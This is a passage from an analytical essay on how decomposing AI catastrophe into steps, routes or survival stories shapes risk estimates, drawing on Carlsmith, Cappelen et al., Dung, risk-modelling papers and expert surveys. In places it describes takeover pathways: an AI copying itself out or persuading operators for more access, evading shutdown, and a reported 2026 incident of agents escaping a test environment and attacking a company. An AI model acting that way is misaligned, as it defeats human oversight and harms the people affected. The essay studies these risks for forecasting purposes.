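De Canson goes further and rejects the argument that a catch-all can't have a probability. People can have evidence about a possibility without being able to describe it. For example, someone who has never heard of short stories might get a wrapped book from a friend who loves experimental literature. The recipient has good reason to think it is neither a novel nor a book of poems, without being able to say what else it could be. De Canson adds that many named hypotheses are just as hard to judge. A person with no training in physics can't assess two rival theories any better than "some other theory".

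This argument seems right, and the Good-Turing estimate illustrates it. The factory can assign new causes a 7% probability without identifying any of them, because its records show how often past incidents would have been surprises. Whether a catch-all can have a useful probability depends on whether there is a relevant record of surprises.

Forecasters of AI catastrophe have to judge which past record to use. Someone who looks at the first launches of new rockets will expect unlisted causes to matter a great deal, but someone who looks at feared technologies that turned out to be safe may expect them to matter less. Forecasters also have to consider safeguards that nobody has thought of yet, which belong in a catch-all among the reasons a catastrophe might not happen.

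A forecaster who can't settle on one probability for the catch-all can try several. If the listed pathways add up to 5% and no two can happen together, a catch-all of 1% gives a total of 6%, and a catch-all of 20% gives 25%. The difference matters only for precautions that are worth taking at 25% but not at 6%.

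## Calculations of AI risk from listed pathways

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith allowed only a percentage point or two for unlisted scenarios in one of the best-known calculations of AI risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he estimated the chance that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He listed six conditions this requires, all of which must hold, and estimated the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones hold.

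| Condition | Probability, if the earlier conditions hold |
|---|---|
| People are able to build AI systems capable enough to pose the danger by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers all of humanity | 40% |
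| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would "probably" add one or two percentage points for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six conditions, an addition he calls "especially unprincipled". This would increase the listed risk by 20% to 40%. Benjamin and colleagues suggested a margin of about 100% for a new rocket built with familiar technology. Carlsmith's margin is small by comparison, though nobody knows what margin is right for AI.

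Small changes to the list or to the numbers move the answer a good deal:

| Change to Carlsmith's calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.1% |
| Add one or two points for other power-seeking scenarios | 6–7% |
| Add a seventh required condition, at 80% | 4.1% |
| Assume that people will be able to build the systems by 2070 | 7.9% |
| Add two independent routes to catastrophe, at 3% and 2%, to the rounded 5% | 9.7% |
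| Lower every condition by ten percentage points | 1.6% |
| Raise every condition by ten points, and the last one to 100% | 12.7% |

The two added routes could be a pandemic that terrorists start with the help of AI and a war that automated weapons start by accident. Their probabilities, 3% and 2%, are invented. Combining them with Carlsmith's 5% gives a total of 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 9.7%. Carlsmith was estimating only the risk from AI systems that seek power, so anyone who quotes his 5% as the risk of AI catastrophe in general is treating every other route as if it had a probability of zero.

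Adding a condition is legitimate only if the earlier ones don't already cover it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument with a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith's first condition already concerns systems that understand their situation well. Someone who added the separate claim to Carlsmith's list, gave it a probability of 80%, and multiplied it by the others would count much of the same doubt twice.

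### Whether listing steps lowers the estimate

By 2016 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had criticised this style of calculation as the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver argued in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican presidential nomination and had at best a 50% chance at each. Six stages at 50% give 1.6%, and Silver put the chance at 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. His chance would then have been at most 25% by Silver's figures, but it was 75% on prediction markets.

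A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than forecasters first thought, so Silver should have asked how likely Trump was to pass both of the last two stages if he had already passed the others. If the answer was 75%, the forecast in August 2015 should have been 0.5⁴ × 0.75, or 4.7%, which is three times as high but still low. Another version of the article, *multiple stage fallacy*, acknowledges that Silver may not have been wrong to consider the nomination unlikely. Trump won it, but a single outcome can't show whether 2% or 5% was the better forecast.

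Yudkowsky writes in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that even people who know they should assume the earlier stages happened find it hard to adjust far enough when those stages are purely hypothetical. To see how much this can matter, suppose a catastrophe happens only if four safeguards fail. A forecaster thinks AI companies are equally likely to be careful or careless. Each safeguard has a 20% chance of failing if they are careful and an 80% chance if they are careless. Before anything has gone wrong, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying four of these chances gives 6.3%.

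But the first failure would be evidence that the companies are careless, so it raises the chance of a second to 68%. Two failures raise the chance of a third to 76%, and three raise the chance of a fourth to 79%. The correct product is 20.6%, more than three times the naive product. A forecaster who adjusts only half as far as they should gets about 12%.

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of steps can underestimate risk for other reasons. Some of the steps may not be necessary. For example, an AI system might be able to gain power either by copying itself to outside computers or by persuading its operators to give it more access. A forecaster who treats copying as a required step leaves out the second path. Many people also avoid probabilities close to 100%. If ten steps each have a 99% chance of happening, the chance that they all happen is about 90%, but a forecaster who cautiously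 gives each step 90% gets about 35%.

Carlsmith multiplied conditional probabilities, so he avoided the simplest form of the error. Caution about extreme probabilities can't have lowered his total much either, because most of his conditions are not close to certain. In Costello and Watts's random-error model with d at 0.05, a true 95% becomes 90.5% and a true 40% becomes 41%. If Carlsmith's figures were the true probabilities, these shifts would lower his total only from 5.1% to 4.7%.

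Failing to adjust far enough is the more serious possibility. In a world where AI systems already seek power and cause harm, people's controls are probably weaker than Carlsmith expects today, which also makes disempowerment more likely. If the probability of his fifth condition were 60% instead of 40%, the total probability would be 7.7%.

Multiplying probabilities is still valid if each one assumes the earlier steps have happened, and even very good forecasters use this method. Someone who refuses to divide a question into steps needs another way to answer it. A post on Tim van Gelder's website, *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016), discusses the opposite mistake, in which people allegedly fail to multiply the probabilities along a chain of independent events. For example, they may think a plan with ten steps, each 90% likely to succeed, will probably work, when its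 chance is about 35%.

Forecasters can use the steps to test an intuitive estimate. Suppose someone's intuition is that the risk from power-seeking AI is 20%. If catastrophe requires six equally likely steps, each would need a probability of about 76%. If that seems too high for several steps, the person has a reason to lower their estimate, unless they can name a route to catastrophe that avoids those steps.

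Listing routes can also lead forecasters to overestimate risk. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse of Yudkowsky's complaint, which arises when people combine alternatives instead of steps. Ten independent routes with a true probability of 1% each have a combined probability of 9.6%. If a forecaster gives each one 4%, which still sounds low, the total is 34%. The argument that catastrophe is likely because it could happen in many ways therefore depends on accurate estimates of very small probabilities. The argument that it is unlikely because it needs many steps has the same problem with very large probabilities.

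### Obstacles to a good outcome

Yudkowsky thought a calculation about cryonics showed the problem more clearly than Silver's forecast did. Cryonics companies preserve people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Jeff Kaufman had broken the chance of this working into a series of things that must go right, and had asked other people for their estimates. He responded to Yudkowsky in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and has said that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps and that he hadn't made this clear enough.

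Suppose someone estimates unaided that cryonics has a 10% chance of working. They then think of twelve obstacles, such as dying far from a hospital or the company going bankrupt in thirty years. If they give each obstacle an 80% chance of being avoided, the product is 6.9%, and if they give each one 70%, it is 1.4%. To get back to 10%, they would need an average of 83%, which few people can tell from 80% by intuition.

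The list makes cryonics look less promising because it names things that could prevent a good outcome. Carlsmith's conditions make AI look less dangerous because each one is a point at which the catastrophe might not happen. This fits the symmetry in support theory, where unpacking the alternative to an event lowers the event's judged probability. A list of steps can therefore make people too hopeful about AI if the steps lead to disaster, or too worried if they lead to safety.

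### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list the ways humanity could survive instead of the ways AI could destroy it. They describe four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
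- **Oversight:** some systems do have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity survives if any one of the four stories comes true. To calculate the risk, a forecaster estimates the chance that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies the four figures. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. They define destruction as extinction, near-extinction or a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices, but don't include AI systems merely holding political control.

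They illustrate the method with several imaginary forecasters, who give each story these chances of success if the previous ones have failed:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
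| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Even one forecaster's uncertainty produces a wide range. A person who puts each story somewhere between 5% and 25% gets a risk between 32% and 81%. (Cappelen and colleagues give the lower figure as 24%, apparently a slip.)

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Suppose the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, which leaves at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk below 5%, a forecaster must then believe that alignment or oversight would succeed more than 75% of the time. Cappelen and colleagues consider this quite a strong attitude, but it doesn't seem so strong. Plenty of sensible people would give 80% to a claim they thought was probably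 true, and a forecaster who gave 80% both to the plateaus and to alignment or oversight would arrive at a risk of 4%.

The estimate also depends on the number of stories. A forecaster who finds 50% reasonable for every story gets a risk of 25% with two stories, 6.25% with four and 1.6% with six. The last figure is the same product as Silver's for Trump. Cappelen and colleagues mention that a forecaster could add a category for "other survival stories", but see no obvious reason why this would vindicate the strong optimist. That seems right, since the category would need to be very likely to succeed. A 20% chance of success would lower the moderate optimist's risk only from 6.25% to 5%.

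The method is partly meant to make people who expect survival defend their assumptions. People tend to object that stories of destruction are speculative. Cappelen and colleagues reply that stories of survival are speculative too, and they raise objections to each one. They argue, for instance, that enormous investment makes a technical plateau doubtful, and that a ban would require rival countries and companies to give up what they are competing for.

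Reading a list like this could raise or lower people's estimates of the risk. A survival story followed by three objections may look weak, and support theory predicts a different effect from weak alternatives than Dasgupta and colleagues' sampling model does. An experimenter could test which effect occurs by giving some readers the four stories alone and others the stories with the objections.

### Upper and lower bounds

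Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, replied in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that the survival method can only provide an upper bound on the risk. If Cappelen and colleagues have missed a way to survive, the true risk is lower than they calculated. The traditional method of arguing for particular routes to disaster provides a lower bound, because each missed route makes the total too low.

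Dung gives an example of a survival story that the list of four might miss. Many superhumanly intelligent AI systems could exist at once, with goals that conflict with ours, and each might be unable to take over because the others would stop it. In this scenario, no plateau has occurred, the systems are not aligned, and people are not overseeing them. Cappelen and colleagues count such cases as oversight, but Dung considers them a very atypical form of it.

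He also argues that widening a category, or adding a catch-all, doesn't solve the problem, because a scenario affects an estimate only if the forecaster thinks of it. Someone who has never imagined rival AI systems holding each other back will give oversight the same probability whether or not the definition of oversight includes that scenario. Fischhoff and colleagues found the same neglect among students given shortened fault trees, but here it applies to ways of staying safe.

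Dung proposes using both methods and concluding that the risk lies between the two results. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong, so the comparison also tests the estimates. A strong optimist who accepted Carlsmith's 5% as a lower bound would fail this test, because their upper bound is 0.01%.

This reasoning is sound if the probabilities are correct. Omitting routes to catastrophe can then only make the total for the listed routes too low, and omitting survival stories can only make the chance that all the listed stories fail too high. But forecasters have to estimate these probabilities, and their errors can be larger than the error from the omissions.

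Suppose the true risk is 6%. A forecaster lists ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, which account for 4 of the 6 percentage points. The forecaster also lists four survival stories, each with a true 60% chance of failing if the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all four fail is 13%, and an unlisted fifth story lowers the risk to 6%. The table shows what the forecaster concludes in three cases.

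| | All judgments correct | Each route judged at 1% | Each route at 1%, each story's chance of failing at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Upper bound | 13% | 13% | 4.1% |
| Is the true 6% above the lower bound and below the upper one? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the comparison reveal an error? | No error to find | No | Yes |

The middle case is the worrying one because overestimating each route by 0.6 percentage points produces a range of 10% to 13%, which is narrow and consistent but wrong. The experiments on separate judgments suggest that this mistake is realistic, since Hill's planners gave five exits a combined 72% when they put the whole at 22%. The upper bound can also be too low, because it is a product of four judgments. A forecaster who hesitates to say that a survival story is very likely to fail will underestimate it, for the same reason that a chain of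 nearly certain steps comes out too low.

The two bounds must also refer to the same event. Carlsmith's figure covers disempowerment by 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead and exclude loss of political control alone. The difference in periods doesn't invalidate the lower bound, because the longer period includes the years before 2070. But Cappelen and colleagues might count as survival some futures that Carlsmith would count as disempowerment, so his 5% could exceed the risk they are trying to estimate.

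### Searching for hazards systematically

Cappelen and colleagues and Carlsmith each worked with a few items. Other researchers have adapted engineers' methods to search for hazards more thoroughly, usually to help companies and regulators judge a particular AI system. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a workbook that takes assessors through a system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could harm.

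For each item, assessors ask what would become possible if that item alone reached the highest plausible level. They consider harm from things the system does well and from things it does badly, because the combination can be worse than either. For example, a system that plans brilliantly but doesn't understand side effects could carry out a harmful plan efficiently. Assessors then trace pathways forwards from a capability to the harm it could cause, and backwards from a harm to its possible sources. This should turn up more of the causes that people forget than asking experts what worries them would, although Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may anchor on the workbook's examples.

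To estimate how likely a scenario is, assessors divide it into steps. In a simple version, they multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone then misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. They express the result as a broad band instead of an exact figure. The highest band runs from even odds to 1 in 10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than 1 in a trillion. They then use a table to convert the likelihood and severity of the harm into a risk level from 0 to 9.

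The workbook reports the highest risk level that any scenario reached, so that many minor scenarios can't hide a serious one. It doesn't add the scenarios together, so a longer list can't inflate the result by addition, as it did for Hill's planners. But the maximum also leaves out the combined risk of many scenarios. If a hundred independent scenarios each have a 1 in 200 chance of causing the same level of harm, the chance that at least one happens is 39%, but the workbook would still report the level for a single 1 in 200 scenario.

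Dividing a scenario more finely can lower the reported risk. Suppose one pathway has a probability of 1 in 50, which falls in a band from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. If an assessor splits it into ten versions at 1 in 500 each, every version falls in the next band down, although the total danger is the same. Splitting had the opposite effect in the car experiment, where dividing a branch increased its share.

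Taking the maximum also biases the result upward. Suppose twenty scenarios all belong in the same band, and an assessor has an independent 5% chance of putting each one a band too high. The chance that at least one ends up too high is 64%, and the result is then too high as well. When team members still disagree after discussing their reasons, the method uses their highest estimate, which adds to the bias. Wisakanto and colleagues do this deliberately to avoid underestimating risks. That is understandable for a safety check, but it makes the output a poor estimate of probability.

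They also acknowledge that their method can't completely deal with "unknown unknowns" and recommend leaving an ample buffer for them. The overall score is the highest level among the scenarios that assessors wrote down, so a cause that nobody thought of doesn't affect it.

### Estimating the damage from cyberattacks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do calculate totals. They developed their method on cyberattacks that criminals or governments carry out with help from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. For each scenario, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

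Murray and colleagues start their search for scenarios with lists of attackers, targets and methods of attack, which can be combined in 560 ways. They keep a few of these, mostly ones that have been common in the past. They drop implausible combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and add some new elements for variety. They admit that this favours familiar scenarios over, say, an AI agent attacking self-driving cars, but think the bias may be justified because new kinds of attack probably make up little of the risk over the next 12 months. That defence is fair for next year's cybercrime, but it would not work for an unprecedented catastrophe, for which new scenarios matter most.

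Murray and colleagues address criticisms of multi-stage estimates in several ways. They leave out steps that would help an attacker but aren't necessary, and steps that could fail only for a reason an earlier step already covers. Experts judge each step assuming that the previous ones succeeded.

They also stop dividing a step when the division would do more harm than good. An expert who judges whether a government could break into a network draws on general knowledge of how often such attempts succeed by any means. If the model lists particular ways in, it will miss some, and the experts' estimates for the listed ways will leave those out. The same applies to any list of failure modes, so a forecaster who has good data on how often the overall event happens should use that rather than a list of parts.

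For most steps, experts estimate how the probability would change if attackers had a more capable AI system. They first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. A computer then repeatedly draws values from these ranges and calculates the total risk each time.

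How the computer combines experts' estimates can affect the result more than any single estimate. Suppose an attack has four steps, and one expert gives each step a 90% chance of success while another gives each 30%. Averaging their estimates at each step gives 60%, which implies a 13% chance that all four steps succeed. But the first expert's estimates imply a 66% chance that the whole attack succeeds and the second's imply 0.8%, which average 33%. Murray and colleagues avoid the lower figure by taking all the values in each draw from one expert.

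Their treatment of omissions is less careful. Engineers can include a "leak" term for the chance that something happens in a way the model doesn't describe. Suppose an attacker can get into a network in two listed ways, which work independently with probabilities of 20% and 10%. The chance of getting in is

1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%

With a leak of 10%, it becomes

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 35%

A chain of steps that includes this one would then be about a quarter more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues recognise the importance of the leak term, or catch-all, but set its probability to zero for simplicity.

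Some of Murray and colleagues' checks test whether the experts paid attention and whether the estimates are consistent. They gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the other nine were right. The researchers also used language models to simulate experts, because the full process can take human experts up to a month of part-time work for one scenario. The simulated experts' estimates closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. Since the two human groups evidently differed, agreement with one is weak evidence of accuracy.

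### Problems the modellers have not solved

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop with 22 experts to describe what such methods still lack. Murray is a co-author. They write that engineers' methods work best when people can specify failure modes in advance, which is possible for a reactor but not for an AI system that can do many kinds of tasks in almost any setting. Nobody has an objective way to tell when a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is incomplete even for cyberattacks, where experts have established lists of the steps attackers take, and no equivalent list exists for loss of control over AI systems.

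Because models cover only some scenarios, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many of them in effect give lower bounds on risk. They add that a lower bound can help a government compare precautions but is less suitable for deciding whether a system is safe enough to release. As with Dung's bounds, a model that overestimates the risk from its listed scenarios may not give a lower bound.

The steps in a scenario are also seldom independent. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Most current models nevertheless assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. As in the example of careful and careless companies, the assumption makes a chain of steps look less likely than it is. Modelling the connections properly takes a lot of work, because a model with five quantities has 10 pairs that might be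 related, and one with ten has 45.

Workshop participants also doubted that more detailed models would be better. When there is little evidence about each step, extra steps add guesses and can give a false impression of accuracy. Modellers can check how much the result changes when they vary each input, but this only shows which guesses affect it most. They can't check their predictions against actual events, as insurers can with floods, because the catastrophes they model have not happened.

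Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Weather forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well, but models of AI catastrophe have no track record on which to base such weights. Agreement between models should still increase confidence somewhat, if their makers worked independently and didn't all start from the same published list of AI risks.

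## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI catastrophe

Most quoted estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe come from surveys and forecasting tournaments, not from models. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people a packed or unpacked question about AI catastrophe. The existing surveys differ in their wording, respondents and the period they cover, so they give only indirect evidence about how listing failure modes affects estimates.

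### A narrower event with a higher probability

The closest anyone has come is a series of surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. According to its *FAQ* on the methods of the 2023 survey, the group randomly chose which respondents got which questions. So if two versions of a question get different answers, the cause should be the wording or chance, not the kind of people who answered.

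In the 2022 survey, some researchers estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others estimated the probability that people's failure to control AI would cause the same outcome. The median answer was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome and so can't be more probable than all of them together.

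One explanation is that the narrower question gives people a mechanism they may not picture when they read the general question. If so, a list of mechanisms might also raise estimates. But medians can exaggerate small differences when people answer in round numbers. If nobody answers between 5% and 10%, for example, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering 5% or less falls from 51% to 49%.

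*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Thirteen points is a sizeable difference for a change of wording, but comparing the medians would make it look like a doubling of the risk, because the share giving at least 10% crosses one half. Answers to a single version also varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 of the researchers answered the general question. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

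AI Impacts published a fourth survey in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the median for the general question rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the new median only just reached 10%.

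The mean for the three versions together was 18.2%, which implies that the other two averaged about 18.1%. If one of those two was again about loss of control, researchers could have rated it much higher than the general event only if they rated the remaining version much lower, which is possible given the pooled mean.

A different pair of questions gives stronger evidence that wording affects these researchers' answers. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when it would be possible to automate every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be fairly close. But in the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2042 and the second by 2098. The definitions differ somewhat, but AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. The more concrete wording, "every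 occupation", may have made the event seem more distant by making people think of particular jobs that would be hard to automate.

The results may not represent AI researchers in general, either. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10% of the recipients answered. If only 30% of those who didn't answer would have given a 10% chance or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 32% instead of 51%, and the median would be below 10%.

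### Dangers people name without a list

Researchers have also asked people what dangers come to mind, without giving them a list. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. When AI Impacts gave its respondents a set of scenarios, 46% said that powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved substantial or extreme concern.

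The two figures are compatible, because a person can be very concerned about something that isn't their main concern. AI Impacts' respondents also worried most about less dramatic scenarios. For example, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making it easier to spread false information.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on public awareness of existential risks, asked people in the United States and the Netherlands for the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. Only about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI. Some of the others must have thought of AI and ranked it fourth or lower, but many probably didn't think of it at all. A questionnaire that mentions AI would bring it to mind for both groups.

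A survey could use open questions to test whether lists work by reminding people. If so, reading a list should raise estimates mostly among respondents whose own answers had left out important pathways.

### Experts and superforecasters

Surveys usually take a few minutes, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took months. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 for experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a very good record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants tried to persuade one another and could revise their forecasts. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the results for human extinction caused by AI by 2100:

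| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The tournament covered other risks to humanity too. It is tempting to add up the medians for the listed causes, subtract the sum from the median for extinction as a whole, and treat the remainder as the forecasters' allowance for unlisted causes. This doesn't work because medians don't have to add up, even if every forecaster is perfectly coherent. Here are three invented forecasters who each worry about something different:

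| | AI | Pandemic | Anything else | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Second forecaster | 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Third forecaster | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% |

The medians for the three causes add up to 0.3%, less than a tenth of the median total. The sum of the medians can also be too high. If each forecaster gave 3% to two of the causes and 0.1% to the third, every cause would have a median of 3%. The medians would add up to 9%, although each forecaster's total would be 6.1%. To estimate how much forecasters allow for unlisted causes, an analyst should subtract each person's listed risks from that person's total before taking a median. Means avoid the problem, because the mean of the totals equals the sum of the means, but a few very high answers can dominate a mean.

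The answer format also affects people's estimates. People answering in whole percentages can't choose anything between 0% and 1%, but with odds they can easily write 1 in 10,000. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the general public, changing the format affected the estimates so much that its own staff were surprised. One of them thought the format had probably influenced the tournament too.

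The answer options in a survey could have a similar effect. One questionnaire on AI risk offered fourteen answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which a critic thought made low answers look normal. Another offered seven ranges, only one of which was below 5%. If people tend to spread probability evenly across the options, the first questionnaire should produce lower estimates than the second.

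### Eighty hours of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned domain experts. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

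At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

Rosenberg and colleagues' project is relevant to lists of failure modes, although it didn't test one. The sceptics had plenty of time to learn how AI could cause a catastrophe, and both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so forgotten pathways can't explain much of the disagreement that remained. A list would probably do more for people who have never thought about the subject. However, the project had no comparison group, and participants may have kept their first answers because they had been recruited to represent a side.

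The concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% is also hard to interpret, because three of the six who lowered their estimates were responding to news from outside the project rather than to what the sceptics had told them. These three attributed the change to policymakers and the public starting to notice AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Sceptics tended to doubt theoretical arguments with many steps but said demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. The most useful question that would be settled by 2030 was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

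At least one alarming demonstration has occurred since then. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* (smartmania.cz, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Asking the same sceptics again would show whether such an event affects them more than 80 hours of argument did.

The two groups' estimates were much closer when they considered a longer period and more kinds of harm. Rosenberg and colleagues listed several bad outcomes that could happen over the next thousand years. These included AI causing extinction (deliberately, by accident or through misuse), misaligned AI halving the population, and AI making people's lives miserable. The median probability that at least one would happen was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned.

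The sceptics' 30% is 250 times their 0.12% estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100. The longer period can't explain this gap by itself if the annual risk is constant, because 0.12% over 77 years becomes only about 1.5% over a thousand. But the sceptics expected the danger to come later. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The thousand-year question also covered outcomes much less severe than extinction.

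Listing the outcomes may also have raised the figure. They were worded to be mutually exclusive, so their probabilities could be added. If the 30% came from adding separate answers, it could be inflated in the same way as the 72% that Hill's search planners gave to five exits. The sceptics' two answers differ in period, severity and format, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributed.

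### Twenty-four risks and no total

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contains the longest list of risks that a large panel has judged. The researchers recruited 272 experts in 37 countries for a Delphi study, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

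The list had 24 risks, including fraud, discrimination, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. That threshold is far less severe than extinction, so the results aren't comparable with the tournament's.

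Experts estimated the probability of catastrophic harm from AI in two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no measures against AI risks beyond their current ones. In "pragmatic mitigations", they take practical, cost-effective measures. The table gives the average estimates for some of the most serious risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
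| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and all 24 had at least a 5% chance even with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, and they warn against calculating this from the separate figures because the risks are probably correlated. If 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance each and the other six had 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 89% if the risks were independent. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 10%, or 21.5% using the actual figure for dangerous capabilities.

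The categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". One such attack might count as two catastrophes. The list also has no catch-all, so experts had nowhere to record risks outside the 24 categories. The study can't show whether the experts would have neglected a catch-all, as people did with the car fault tree, or whether going through the list changed their estimate of the overall danger.

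Like the physicians in Tel Aviv, many of the experts judged only part of the list. They rated the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. A specialist who judges three or four risks has no reason to notice that the panel's figures for all 24 add up to more than 200%. The sum can exceed 100% because several catastrophes could happen in five years, but few of the experts may have meant to predict two or more.

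Dividing points among five levels could also have pulled the answers towards equal shares of 20%. If knowledge and equal shares combine as Clemen and Ulu suggest, we can work out how strong the pull could have been. A risk that the panel put at just 5% limits the weight of equal shares to 25%, because a quarter of 20% already accounts for the whole answer. With that weight, the experts' knowledge would support

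(12 − 0.25 × 20) / 0.75 = 9.3%

for a risk at 12%, but 0% for a risk at 5%. So the finding that dangerous capabilities are a serious threat would survive a strong pull towards equal shares, while the finding that every one of the 24 risks has at least a 5% chance of catastrophe might not.

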